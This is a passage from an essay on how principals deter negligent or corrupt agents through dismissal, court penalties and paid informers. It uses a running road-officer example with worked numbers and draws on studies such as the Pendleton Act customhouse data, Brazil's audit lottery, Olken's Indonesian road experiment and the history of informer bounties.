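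The v in the dismissal condition came from the trading rights. The directors could offer a large premium without paying it themselves, and they could revoke it by letter.

Slow letters weaken the threat of dismissal less than one might expect. If dismissal reaches the road officer a year later than before, the premium he must have rises only from 13.3 to 14.8, because he still loses the income forever, starting a year later. The greater danger is that a servant who knows the directors have found him out, and that the letter is already at sea, has a strong incentive to take what he can before it arrives.

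The arrangement also had a drawback, because the Company could not use the time and warehouses that the servant used for his own trade. A principal who rewards agents in this way makes them fear dismissal but also gives them more to gain by neglecting him. Under the condition for deterrence, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-twenty chance of dismissal, a premium deters only breaches worth up to 45% of it a year. If expanding the private trade raises the gains from cheating by more than 45% of the increase in the premium, a more generous trading right makes the servant less obedient.

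Hejeebu's evidence comes from one company, so it cannot show how the same servants would have behaved with high salaries and no private trade. Historians also disagree about how consistently the Company punished those who broke its rules. Still, the case counts against the idea that distance alone makes agents ungovernable, since the directors could threaten distant servants with the loss of private trade they badly wanted to keep.

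### Fixed terms, worthless posts and too many agents

An appointed officer with a fixed term is easier to control than Tocqueville's elected officers if his superior decides on reappointment. Suppose road officers serve four years, and the superior refuses a new term to anyone he has caught neglecting the roads. The required premium rises from 13.3 to about 23, because the loss comes later and an officer who neglects his roads in all four years puts the post at risk only once. If the law forbids a second term, the superior cannot make this threat and needs something else to withhold, such as a pension, a bond or a better post.

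If a post has no premium, the principal can raise the pay or add something the agent values, as the Company did with private trade. This costs money or diverts some of the agent's attention, and a principal who can accept neither must find another way to punish.

If the number of inspections stays fixed, the total cost of premiums rises faster than the number of officers. With 50 visits a year, an officer's chance of a visit is one in four if there are 200 officers, but one in twenty if there are 1,000. The premium for each officer then has to be five times as high, and five times as many officers receive it, so the total cost is 25 times as large, about 66,700 a year instead of 2,700. The principal can hire more inspectors or, as the Gujarat Board did, send the existing ones to the most likely offenders. Complaints from road users can help identify these offenders at little cost, as long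 as the people complaining want the rule kept.

### When the superior rewards loyalty

So far the superior has wanted what the principal wants. A superior who uses his power to reward political friends fails to dismiss idle officers who support him, which lowers q. He also dismisses diligent officers who don't, which makes the post worth less to everyone. Suppose that each year a road officer has a one-in-four chance of losing his post for reasons unrelated to the roads, such as a change of party in the capital. If the superior has a one-in-four chance of noticing neglect, the premium needed to deter it rises from 13.3 to about 58, because an officer who may lose his post whatever he does has less reason to protect it. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the wage also has to be higher when jobs end more often for reasons other than shirking.

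Protecting agents from arbitrary dismissal can therefore strengthen the threat of dismissal for neglect. The United States tried something close to this in its customhouses, which collected the import duties that made up more than half of federal revenue in the early 1880s. A collector headed each customs district, the same office to which the Treasury had sent its orders during the embargo of 1808. The President appointed collectors for four-year terms, and they hired and fired everyone below them, often on party grounds.

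The Pendleton Act of 1883 required customhouses with 50 or more employees to fill their middle ranks by competitive examination, and forbade them to dismiss those employees for their politics. Smaller customhouses were exempt. In *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices*, Moreira and Pérez compare how the two groups changed after the reform, using personnel records for the whole customs service from 1871 to 1893 and each customhouse's receipts and expenses from 1874 to 1893. The two groups had followed similar trends before the Act, which makes the comparison more credible.

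The Act achieved its supporters' aims for staffing. Employees of the large customhouses became 12 percentage points less likely to leave, a one-quarter reduction. The effect was strongest in years when the presidency changed party, and it appeared only in the protected posts. People hired into those posts were also better qualified, in that they were more likely to have held a professional occupation and less likely to have had an unskilled job or none.

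But Moreira and Pérez find no significant fall in the customhouses' expenses and no rise in revenue. Their estimates, which come from a preliminary version of the study, rule out savings of more than 14% and a revenue gain of more than 18%, but not smaller improvements. Moreira and Pérez also cannot tell whether the customhouses got better in other ways, such as clearing goods faster.

One explanation is that the collectors got around the Act by rewarding their friends with worse jobs, since it exempted those that paid $900 a year or less. After 1883 the large customhouses employed many more people in such jobs and fewer clerks and examiners, and the total number of employees did not fall.

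Protection may also have made the staff less afraid. Revenue was higher where more of the employees were new, especially revenue from fines and other items over which officials had much discretion. This would be expected if long-serving officials grew slack or colluded with the merchants. However, this is only an association, and Moreira and Pérez had no direct measure of effort or collusion.

The law still allowed a collector to dismiss a protected clerk for neglecting his work. By the arithmetic above, this threat should have become more effective once clerks no longer expected to lose their posts at the next change of party, but only if collectors used it. If a collector had never cared how well his clerks worked, q was zero both before and after the Act, and a more secure post gave his clerks no new reason to work harder.

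The collectors themselves remained political appointees. Moreira and Pérez estimated how much they mattered by studying those who died in office, since a death changes the head of a customhouse for reasons unrelated to how well it is run. They found that who held the post substantially affected revenue, and that revenue tended to rise after a collector died.

Civil service reforms often leave out the top posts. Moreira and Pérez cite recent studies of Brazil, Ecuador and Ghana, where political appointees work alongside staff hired on merit. They also cite an assessment by an independent agency that rated only 42% of 71 World Bank-funded civil service reforms as successful. Examinations and protected posts limit what a partisan superior can do to his staff, but they do not make him want the work done. For that, someone must be able to dismiss him too.

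## Judicial penalties: what a court can and cannot punish

A judge can punish an officer whom nobody has the power to dismiss, and he can do it without caring about the roads himself. But someone must first prove to him that the officer broke a rule. Suppose that in the road example an accuser can prove neglect one time in ten. The officer gains 30 from a year's neglect, so deterring him takes a fine of 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300, which he can't pay because he owns only 250.

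### Why a heavy fine can replace frequent detection

Catching and convicting people takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) shows that if offenders consider only their average loss, the state does best to keep raising fines and reducing detection until it convicts almost nobody and ruins the few it does convict. Becker thought the saving on enforcement might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught rather few of them.

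If an officer saves 30 by neglecting his road and has a one-in-ten chance of being convicted, the fine must be at least 300 to deter him. Polinsky and Shavell recommend dividing the harm, instead of the officer's gain, by the chance of conviction. If a year's neglect costs the district 60, this gives a fine of 600. An officer who would save 30 then does his work. But an officer whose road runs through a swamp and would cost 70 a year to maintain neglects it and accepts the expected fine of 60, which is better overall because the upkeep would cost more than the harm it prevents. If imposing a fine costs the state 40, the fine should be 640, so that the offender bears that cost too.

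How well harsher penalties can replace detection also depends on how people feel about risk. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think a change in the chance of conviction affects offenders more than a change in the punishment. In his model this means that offenders like risk, so doubling the fine does not make up for halving the chance of conviction. Very large fines weigh heavily on people who dislike risk, so for them Polinsky and Shavell generally favour a fine below the maximum when everyone who causes harm has to pay.

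A lawmaker who sets every fine at the maximum cannot fine worse offences more heavily. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a thief who would lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000. An officer who would lose everything he owns over a blocked ditch risks nothing more by selling the timbers of the bridge.

### The officer who cannot pay

The officer has a one-in-ten chance of losing 250 for neglect, so his expected loss is 25, less than the 30 he gains. He is judgment-proof, meaning he has less to lose than the penalty needed to deter him, though he need not be poor. If accusers could prove neglect 12 times in 100, losing his 250 would be just enough to deter him.

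Taking everything he owns also works only once, because the court then has nothing to take the following year and he can neglect his roads at no risk. Dismissal avoids this problem because it removes him from charge of the roads. At the same one-in-ten chance, a job premium of 33.3 a year deters him as well as a fine of 300 would.

The court could add prison. Polinsky and Shavell advise using fines to the limit first, because prison costs the public money and a fine does not. The officer would then forfeit his 250 and serve a sentence that he would have paid 50 to avoid. (He cannot mend any roads while he is serving it.)

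Becker cites a study in which about half of the people convicted of minor offences could not pay their fines, and suggests letting people pay in instalments. The officer could pay 250 at once and about 5.6 a year from then on, with the annual payments worth another 50 today. Instalments let a court take future income, which dismissal also takes away, but only while the officer keeps earning it where the court can find him.

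Another remedy is to fine a richer party, such as the employer of someone who cannot pay. Polinsky and Shavell argue for this because the employer and employee together would otherwise bear less than the full penalty. The employer then has a reason to control the employee, which works for a firm that can watch and dismiss its staff. If the state fines a district for its officer's neglect, the district needs some way to control the officer, and it may have no more power to do so than the state had. Polinsky and Shavell therefore also see a use for prison where an employer's threats are too weak, for example to stop employees from rigging bids.

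A court can also punish a dangerous act without waiting for an accident. In an example of Polinsky and Shavell's, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of bursting and doing $10 million of damage. If offenders are certain to be caught, a $1 million penalty for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million penalty after it bursts, but the owner might be able to pay only the smaller one. Similarly, an officer might be able to pay a fine for a missing bridge rail but not for the death of a family whose wagon went over the edge.

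### What the accuser has to prove

The farmers in a district may all know that their officer is idle but be unable to prove it. Lawmakers can make the accuser's task easier by changing the offence from one based on fault, where the court punishes the officer only if he fell short of some standard of care, to one of strict liability, where it punishes him whenever the harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell note that a court applying strict liability needs to know only the harm, while a court judging fault must also know what the person stood to gain.

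A bad road in April is easy to prove, so a court could fine the officer for it whatever the cause. Suppose a neglected road always goes bad, a hard winter ruins one in five well-kept roads, and half of all bad roads lead to a fine. A neglectful officer then pays the fine one year in two, and a diligent one pays it one year in ten. Neglect raises the risk by 40 percentage points, so a fine of 75 is enough to deter it, and the officer can easily afford that. But diligent officers pay an average of 7.5 a year in fines for roads ruined by winter. The state has to pay them that much more, or fewer people will take the post. Massachusetts came close to this rule when it made the surveyor answerable for the state of the roads.

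Strict liability doesn't help when the result is as hard to prove as the conduct. An officer might keep travellers waiting, give vague answers and put off every repair until the last permitted day. Tocqueville thought no court could punish this lack of zeal.

### Mistakes, reluctant juries and delay

Suppose someone accuses each officer one year in five, whether he is guilty or not, and the court convicts half of the guilty officers who are accused, which gives the one-in-ten chance of conviction we started from. Now suppose the court also convicts one in ten of the innocent officers who are accused. A guilty officer still has a 10% risk of a fine, but a diligent one has a 2% risk. Neglect therefore adds only 8 percentage points to an officer's risk, and the fine has to rise from 300 to 375 to deter neglect as well as before. Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with stressing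 that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does.

A stricter standard of proof convicts fewer innocent people but acquits more guilty ones. If it cut convictions to one in fifty of the innocent and three in ten of the guilty, neglect would add only 5.6 points to an officer's risk, and the fine would have to be about 536. The stricter standard therefore deters less in this case. But a looser standard also leads people to take excessive precautions, as they often do when they fear being wrongly convicted. An officer might close a sound road after every shower just so he can say he closed it.

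Judges and juries are reluctant to impose heavy penalties, as Becker also mentions, and this can make deterrence impossible. Suppose the chance of conviction is one in five for a trivial fine and falls steadily as the fine rises, reaching zero at 500. A fine of 200 then has a 12% chance of conviction and costs a guilty officer 24 on average. This average peaks at 25, with a fine of 250, so no fine reaches the 30 needed to deter him, even if he is rich. A jury may also acquit because it dislikes the law itself, as some did during the American embargo of 1807–1809, and then a smaller fine may not make conviction more likely.

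Delay also weakens a fine. A fine of 300 paid two years after the neglect deters the officer only as much as 243 paid immediately, so the fine would have to be about 370 to deter him. Dismissal loses force at the same rate when delayed, but a superior can dismiss him within a week. During the two years, witnesses forget what the road looked like, and the officer can transfer his savings to a relative so that the court can't collect.

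### When better evidence leads to worse decisions

So far the officer has known what he ought to do, but agents often have to decide on uncertain information, only part of which a court will later see. A doctor, for example, has test results that anyone can check and his own impression of the patient. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, model an agent who chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative. An unbiased agent wants the project only if it is likely to succeed, while a biased one wants it regardless. If the project fails, a court examines the verifiable information and decides whether to punish the agent. The court never punishes an agent for choosing the safe alternative.

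We can apply the model to an officer who must decide whether to leave an old bridge open after a flood. Nine in 13 bridges are sound. He has an engineer's written report, which is right 74% of the time. He has also looked at the timbers, and his own judgment is right 75% of the time but leaves no record. Leaving the bridge open is worth 1 to the public if it stands and −1 if it collapses, and closing it is worth 0. An honest officer feels these gains and losses as his own. A corrupt one gets 1 from a local miller whenever he leaves the bridge open.

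The difficult cases are those with a report that the bridge is unsafe. If the timbers look good to the officer, the bridge still has a 70.3% chance of being sound, and he should leave it open. If they look bad to him too, the chance is only 20.9%, and he should close it.

Suppose the law fixes a penalty F for any officer whose bridge collapses after a bad report. An honest officer who trusts the timbers leaves the bridge open if

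0.703 ≥ 0.297 × (1 + F)

which holds as long as F is no more than about 1.37. A corrupt officer who has seen two bad signs closes the bridge if his expected penalty, 0.791 × F, is at least 1, so F must be at least 1.26. A penalty of 1.3 leads both of them to the right decision.

Now suppose the engineer gets better instruments, and his report is right 76% of the time. A bridge he condemns is then more likely to collapse. No penalty can deter the corrupt officer without also making the honest officer close bridges he believes to be sound, because deterrence takes a penalty of at least 1.24 and the honest officer starts closing those bridges when the penalty exceeds 1.13.

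The lawmaker can either drop the penalty, so that corrupt officers leave every bridge open, or set it at 1.24, so that honest officers close every bridge that the report condemns. Kuvalekar and colleagues call the second result a chilling effect. The score for each outcome is the number of sound bridges left open minus the number of collapses, per 100 bridges. If half of the officers are corrupt, the score falls from 51 with the less accurate report to 48.5 with the better report and the penalty, or to 45 with the better report and no penalty. Under the penalty, corrupt officers make better decisions than honest ones because they still act on what they saw of the timbers.

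When the report is bad, greater accuracy makes both officers more afraid of the penalty. The honest officer also dreads the collapse itself, so a smaller penalty deters him. Better private judgment instead makes an honest officer more confident when the timbers look good and a corrupt one more afraid when they look bad. If the officer's own judgment were also right 76% of the time, a penalty between about 1.22 and 1.25 would again work for both. Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that in their model more precise unverifiable information never lowers efficiency.

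Better verifiable information causes a loss only near the point where the two critical penalties cross. If the engineer were right 90% of the time, the best policy would be to follow his report whatever the timbers looked like, and the score would be 59. The model implies that a small improvement in the evidence can do harm when the law punishes bad outcomes but not excessive caution, though it does not imply that courts should have worse evidence.

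In the main version of the model, the court is free to decide after the failure, and punishes only an agent who is probably biased. This makes deterrence harder. If the threat of punishment stopped every corrupt officer from leaving a bridge open on two bad signs, a collapse would no longer suggest corruption and the court would acquit, so corrupt officers would have no punishment to fear. At best, either some corrupt officers still take the risk or some honest ones hold back. A penalty fixed in advance avoids this problem, as long as one exists that suits both corrupt and honest officers.

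A superior who sees only the written report has the same problem as a court. One who has climbed under the bridge with the officer can judge the decision on everything the officer knew, even if he could never prove it to anyone else.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In Brazil, an elected mayor and a local legislature decide how a municipality spends the federal money it receives. Since 2003 the federal comptroller's office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. The auditors examine the accounts, inspect building works and check whether services reached people. The office publishes the reports online and sends them to prosecutors, the police and the local judges. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

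Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the repeat visits to measure how an audit affects later conduct. Within each lottery, they compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with those on their first visit. Because the lotteries chose both groups at random, any difference in what the auditors found should be due to the earlier audit. The earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

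The working version, Avis and colleagues (2017), explains why an old audit might still matter. The office held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, so a mayor could not know how likely an audit was during his term. After being audited once, he would think another audit more likely. News of other audits seems to have had a similar effect. According to a political blog, one mayor left on a small aeroplane when the radio announced the arrest of a mayor in a neighbouring town. For each neighbouring municipality audited, corruption was 7.5% lower in places with a local AM radio station, but there was no such effect in places without local media.

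Avis and colleagues find little sign that voters caused the fall in corruption, either by removing corrupt mayors or by frightening those who wanted another term. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors have less to fear from voters, yet the effect of an earlier audit was not significantly different for them. Mayors audited twice within one term, with no election in between, were 12.7% less corrupt than those on a first audit. Among re-elected mayors, the difference was 14.9%, which leaves only about 2 points to be explained by voters choosing better mayors. In a model of mayors and voters that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, expected legal consequences account for 72% of the fall.

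These comparisons are imprecise. The voters' choice could account for as much as 15 points, and the 72% depends on the model's structure. The model's "legal" costs also include any penalty other than lost votes, such as disgrace. But police crackdowns and convictions did become more common after audits, with about 30 more legal actions than the 140 otherwise expected. The increase was concentrated in municipalities with a judicial district, which is hard to explain if only voters mattered.

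A mayor convicted of misconduct also loses the right to run for any office for at least five years. A court can impose this ban on someone who has no money, because the ban takes away future posts instead of savings. It works like dismissal, except that someone has to prove the misconduct first.

The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored food or improperly completed forms. Corruption led to more legal action, but mismanagement did not. This is what we would expect if mayors feared the courts and the courts punished only corruption. Another explanation is that nobody gains much from storing food badly, so there was little incentive for the threat of punishment to offset. The officials may simply have been incompetent.

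### Writing a rule that a court can apply

A legislature that wants good roads can order the officer to clear every ditch by 1 September, or to keep the roads in good repair. Anyone can prove that a ditch was blocked on 2 September. But suppose the officer saves 30 by neglecting the roads, 10 from ditches and 20 from bridges, surfaces and signposts. If the law mentions only ditches, he clears them on 31 August and ignores the rest, which obeys the law fully but is only a third of the work.

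The legislature can lengthen the list of duties, as Massachusetts did with its very detailed laws, but it then has to foresee what every district will need. An officer may have to clear a useless ditch while a bridge that the law doesn't mention is falling down, whereas a superior could send him to the bridge.

An order that tells an officer to keep the roads in good repair also covers a bridge, but a judge then has to decide what good repair means. The judge has much of the discretion a superior would have, but he has not seen the road and does not know what else the officer had to do that month. Because the officer cannot be sure what the judge will require, he may do too much where a failure would be easy to prove and too little elsewhere.

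Courts may apply a vague duty only to extreme cases. Stigler observes that people either leave promises to be creative, noble or steadfast out of contracts or enforce them only against flagrant breaches. Under such a rule, an officer who lets a bridge fall into the river pays a fine, but one who is merely slow does not. This gives the judge little room for favouritism, but most of what the legislature wanted goes unenforced.

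The best wording depends on the task. A precise rule suits duties that officers can fulfill almost entirely by following its letter, such as naming assessors or handing over the tax money. For road repair, a lawmaker might do better with a rule about results, like a fine for a road that wagons cannot pass in April, and accept that some diligent officers will be fined after a hard winter. For work that depends on judgment, such as deciding which bridges to close, a rule about results creates the chilling effect.

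### Protection from arbitrary punishment

Defenders of courts can reply that punishment ought to be difficult. A superior who dislikes an officer's politics can dismiss him by letter, but an accuser with the same motive must still convince a judge that the officer broke a rule that existed at the time.

This protects the principal as well as the officer, because wrongful convictions make fines a weaker deterrent, much as political dismissals weaken the threat of losing a post.

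The protection is weaker when the rule is vague, because a partisan judge can then find fault with almost anyone. A very long list of precise duties also weakens it if every officer will inevitably break one of them, since whoever chooses the cases can then decide whom to ruin. Even an officer who wins his case may have spent much of his savings on it. Stigler counts innocent people's defence costs as an enforcement cost, and argues that the state should in principle repay defendants who are acquitted.

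A court can also do damage even when it punishes only corrupt officers. In the bridge example, when the report is right 76% of the time and the penalty is 1.24, honest officers no longer leave a condemned bridge open, so the court punishes only corrupt ones. But some condemned bridges are sound, and the public loses the use of them.

The case for demanding proof is strongest when the penalty is severe. A superior can take away an officer's post, but a court can take all his savings and put him in prison, and few people would want anyone to use that power on mere suspicion. The same standard of proof, however, lets off an officer whose only fault is slowness. The principal loses more than it gains by insisting on a trial if the superior is fair and most of the trouble is slackness. But if the superior gives posts to his political friends, a competent officer may refuse to serve without the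 right to a trial.

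## Who brings the case: victims, officials and paid informers

The one-in-ten chance of conviction for neglect depends on someone accusing each road officer in one year out of five. A court like the Massachusetts Court of Sessions has to wait for someone to make the accusation. The accuser spends time and money on the case and probably has to go on living near the officer.

The accuser can be a victim, a public prosecutor or an informer, meaning a private person who reports or prosecutes a breach, often for a share of the penalty. A farmer who breaks an axle in a pothole knows exactly where it is, and he has a reason to sue because he hopes for compensation or a better road. But victims notice only the breaches that hurt them.

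A prosecutor draws the same salary whether or not he takes up a case, so he has little reason to accuse an innocent officer, and he can drop a case that isn't worth pursuing. He also has little reason to pursue a guilty officer, unless bringing many cases helps him get promoted. Most of what he knows about the roads comes from other people.

An informer often knows the facts best, since he may be the officer's own clerk or a labourer whom the officer paid for work that nobody did. In principle, an AI system that handles the accounts could also be an informer. A share of the fine gives the informer a reason to sue over breaches that hurt nobody in particular, but he earns it whether or not the suit benefits the public.

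### Harms too small to sue over

Suppose an officer's neglect of a road costs a district 120 a year, or 2 for each of its 60 households. A suit costs 40 and has an even chance of making the officer mend the road. It is worth 60 on average to the district, so someone should bring it. But a household that brought it alone would pay 40 for an average gain of 1. The households could split the cost at about 0.67 each, but each would benefit from the mended road whether or not it paid, so each would rather leave the suit to the others.

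If the whole harm of 120 fell on one mill owner, he would sue alone. A district that relies on victims to sue will therefore tend to have good roads near the mill and bad ones elsewhere, even if bad roads would do the same total harm in both places.

A lawyer can sometimes solve this problem by combining many small claims into one large suit and taking a fee from the proceeds. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, count the American class action against price-fixing firms as private enforcement of this kind. Such a suit requires victims whose financial losses a court can measure. It would not help against the assessor who undervalues his neighbours' farms, because taxpayers in other towns will probably never hear of him.

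### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that the United States Congress prefers to oversee federal agencies through what they call fire alarms rather than police patrols. They were replying to critics who said Congress neglected this duty. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In a fire alarm, they set up procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself.

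McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that no voter objects to, and because it examines only a sample, it misses some breaches that matter to voters. With an alarm, other people do most of the monitoring, and the legislator gets the credit for answering the complaint.

In the road example, 50 inspections a year reach only one officer in four. If neighbours notice neglect 40% of the time as they pass, the state has a better chance of finding out, without paying for visits. But this works only if the neighbours want to complain and have somewhere to take the complaint. Patrols are more useful for breaches that victims cannot see or that the whole neighbourhood profits from.

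Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared the two approaches in an experiment covering more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with money from a national programme. In some randomly chosen villages, officials announced beforehand that government auditors would certainly examine the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. In other randomly chosen villages, the organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money. In some of these, they also gave out anonymous comment forms.

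To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate the materials used. He used these estimates and surveys of local prices and wages to work out what each road should have cost, then compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Making an audit certain cut the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%. Greater participation had little effect on average.

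The invitations reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials, which made up most of the cost. A villager who isn't paid loses his own money, while everyone who uses the road shares the loss from stolen gravel. The comment forms helped when schools distributed them but not when neighbourhood heads did, probably because some heads sided with the project leaders and chose who received the forms.

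The audits did not stop theft, even though every project leader knew that the auditors were coming. An auditor may find irregular paperwork without being able to prove that anyone stole, so punishment is far from certain even when an audit is guaranteed. Audited projects also hired more of their leaders' relatives, which suggests that jobs replaced some other favours.

The experiment compared a very large increase in auditing with fairly mild encouragement for villagers to take part, so it does not show that officials always monitor better than villagers. The villagers were also paid nothing for finding theft.

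### Paying the neighbour half the fine

Suppose a neighbour has a 0.4 chance of seeing a year's neglect. If he sues, a true charge succeeds with a chance of 0.5. A false charge against a diligent officer succeeds with a chance of 0.3, since the cause of a bad road is hard to prove either way. A suit costs the neighbour 40, and if he wins he receives half of the fine F. A true suit pays if

0.5 × F/2 > 40, or F > 160

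and a false one pays if

0.3 × F/2 > 40, or F > 267

A fine between these two figures rewards true suits but not false ones. With a fine of 200, a suit costs the neighbour 40 and brings him an average of 50 if it is true and 30 if it is false. Because the neighbour can sue, an officer who neglects his roads has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of a fine, double the one-in-ten chance that made him judgment-proof. His expected loss is 40, which is more than the 30 he saves, and he can pay the fine out of his 250.

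The gap between 160 and 267 exists only because the court is more likely to convict on a true charge than on a false one. If false charges succeeded with a chance of 0.45, they would be profitable at any fine above 178, so informers would gain from suing diligent officers at the fine of 200. A court that convicts too readily therefore punishes more of the innocent officers brought before it and also encourages informers to bring more false charges.

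### When the accuser sells his silence

A neighbour who has seen the neglect expects to gain 10 from suing. The officer expects to lose 100, which is half of 200. Both therefore expect to be better off than at trial if the officer privately pays the neighbour between 10 and 100 not to sue.

Such a payment also punishes the officer, but it may be too small to deter him. The neighbour catches him only 40% of the time, so the payment must be at least 75 for his expected loss to match the 30 he saves by neglecting the road. If the two men split the difference and settle on 55, his expected loss is only 22, and he still gains from neglect. The state receives no fine, the road stays bad, and the court's records show no offences in the district.

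An honest officer may also face demands for money. A false suit at a fine of 200 would cost him 60 on average, so he might pay 20 to avoid it. He can refuse if he knows that the neighbour would lose 10 by suing. But a man who makes such demands of many officers may be willing to lose money on a few suits to make his threats credible.

Landes and Posner point out that letting anyone sue makes private settlements less attractive, because paying off one accuser does not protect the offender from the next. They add that the first accuser sometimes has the only evidence. The officer might need to silence only one farmer on a remote road, but he would have to pay off everybody on a busy one.

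### Giving the accuser the whole fine

Besides pensions for honest officials, Becker and Stigler proposed a more radical remedy, in which private people and firms would investigate offences and prosecute the offenders. A successful prosecutor would keep the whole fine, and an unsuccessful one would pay the defendant's legal costs. Becker and Stigler argued that a public official usually gains less from enforcing the law than the offender loses, so both can gain from a bribe. A prosecutor who keeps the whole fine has less reason to accept one.

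The proposal works fairly well in the road example. Suppose the fine is still 200 and the officer's defence costs 30. The neighbour now expects to gain 45 from a true suit, since he wins 100 on average, spends 40 and pays an average of 15 towards the defence. A guilty officer expects to lose 115, including his own defence costs if he is convicted. If they settle halfway between these amounts, the officer pays 80. His expected loss from neglect is then 32, which is just enough to deter it. The neighbour loses 1 on average from a false suit, because he has to pay the defence costs seven times in ten.

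But if whoever brings the case keeps the whole fine, an offender can report himself and collect it. Landes and Posner describe a thief who takes $10 at a time, with a 1% chance of conviction and a $1,000 fine. If he hears that an enforcer is close, he turns himself in first and collects the fine. Even if he has to return the $10 when caught, the expected cost of each theft falls from $10 to ten cents. A law could bar offenders from collecting, but a thief could still ask a friend to accuse him. This works less well when the state keeps half. A road officer who arranged for a friend to sue him would still lose 100 out of a fine of 200, as much as he expects to lose at a trial.

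Landes and Posner's main objection is that private enforcers would enforce too much. In Becker's argument, a high fine lets the state spend less on catching people, but it gives private enforcers a reason to spend more.

In Landes and Posner's model of competing enforcers, a higher fine always raises the chance of conviction, although the number of convictions may fall because fewer people offend. Suppose that catching a quarter of offenders costs 25 per offence and catching half costs 100. With a fine of 100, enforcers who catch a quarter collect 25 per offence and just cover their costs. If the legislature doubles the fine, they would collect 50 for the same spending, so more enforcers enter until together they catch half of all offenders and spend 100 per offence. A public authority that was content with the original average penalty of 25 would respond to the higher fine by catching only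 one offender in eight.

A single firm with the sole right to prosecute would enforce less than competing firms, because it would take into account that deterring offenders reduces its own income. In the model, it would still enforce too much. A tax on enforcers would also reduce enforcement, but the enforcer would again receive less than the offender pays, so both could gain from a bribe.

Landes and Posner compare private enforcers with an ideal public authority, and they say the comparison does not prove that actual officials are better. They also doubt that private enforcers would deliberately convict more innocent people, since a true charge usually costs less to prove than a false one. They do mention a subtler abuse, in which an enforcer who could stop an offence waits until it is complete and the penalty is larger. For example, a neighbour who sees a loose bridge rail in May might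 not report it until it falls off in July.

Too much enforcement matters little in the road example, where the state wants to deter all neglect. It matters more when a law imposes heavy penalties for small or accidental breaches, because informers earn as much from these as from serious ones and can often prove them more easily.

### Informers in Massachusetts, England and Rhode Island

Tocqueville found Massachusetts using informers for the reason given above. In one case he cites, a town that neglected its duty faced a fine of $200 to $500. The legislature expected that nobody would care enough to sue, so it allowed any citizen to bring the case and keep half of the fine. Similarly, if a man refused to do his share of road work, the surveyor could prosecute him and keep half of the penalty. Tocqueville thought the method dangerous because it secured obedience to the law by degrading morals.

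The Americans had taken the practice from England, where it went back to the fourteenth century. According to Landes and Posner, England had no public prosecutors, so Parliament and towns paid bounties for convictions, and the Crown split fines with whoever brought the offender to court. In the seventeenth century, informers often prosecuted religious groups. Later, according to Pfander's *Public Law Litigation in Eighteenth Century America*, religious groups began informing to enforce public morals, and distributed manuals that advised informers on how to make a better impression. The government took over most enforcement during the nineteenth century, but common informers could still sue without having suffered any harm until Parliament abolished their actions in 1951. By then they were best known for suing cinemas and other places of entertainment that opened on Sundays.

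Informers did some of their most admirable work against the slave trade. In 1794 Congress prohibited Americans from taking part in the international trade. The law let private informers bring cases and, according to Phelps Dunbar's *The Constitutional Battle Over False Claims Act Qui Tams* (2025), gave them half of what they recovered, including from the forfeiture of the ship. The victims could not realistically have sued, since they were captives on board or already sold. Local officials were not eager to bring cases. By some estimates, Rhode Island merchants ran 60 to 90% of the American slave trade during the eighteenth century.

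Quakers and other opponents of slavery in Rhode Island founded the Providence Society for Abolishing the Slave-Trade, which raised money and hired prominent lawyers. In one early case, a federal judge ordered a forfeiture against John Brown, a leading merchant and politician. The Society, other informers and federal officials then brought more cases. Voyages to Africa became less frequent during the late 1790s and early 1800s, when enforcement was fairly intense.

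The merchants fought back by assaulting an informer named John Leonard. When the government auctioned a forfeited ship, they also kidnapped the federal official who was going to bid against its former owners. President Jefferson later pardoned convicted traders and put an important customs district under a man who had taken part in slaving voyages. The appointee showed little interest in enforcing the law against his former associates, and the voyages increased again.

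Informers and officials both brought cases, so it is unclear how much of the decline in voyages was due to the informers alone. But the informers' suits show that a private accuser can act when local officials would rather not, as long as judges are still willing to convict. The accuser still needs officials to seize and sell the ship. The Society's members also cared more about stopping the trade than about their share of the money, so they had less reason than an ordinary informer to settle quietly.

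### Why Congress stopped paying customs officers by the catch

American customs officers were a kind of paid informer. For most of the period before 1874, they received a share, called a moiety, of the fines and forfeitures they brought in, including those under the embargo of 1807–1809. The law allowed very large forfeitures for false invoices, so officers had strong reasons to search merchants' books for mistakes.

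In the best-known case, Phelps, Dodge & Company, a New York metals importer, paid about $271,000 in 1873 to settle a charge of undervaluing its imports. The duty at stake was a tiny fraction of that sum. Part of the money went to Chester Arthur, the port's collector and a future president. Landes and Posner's model predicts this kind of enforcement, in which a penalty far above the harm draws enforcers to small breaches. Merchants protested, and Congress passed the Anti-Moiety Act of 1874, which put the officers on salaries but kept some rewards for catching smugglers.

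In *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), Nicholas Parrillo explains why American governments gave up such payments in one field after another. Legislators had introduced bounties to enforce demanding laws on people who did not want to obey them. They came to believe the bounties did harm, because a merchant who thinks an officer is hunting for profit stops trusting him and hides what he can. No government can search every crate and ledger, so it depends on most people complying without force. On Parrillo's account, salaries helped officers win that cooperation, partly because a salaried officer could overlook an honest mistake without losing money.

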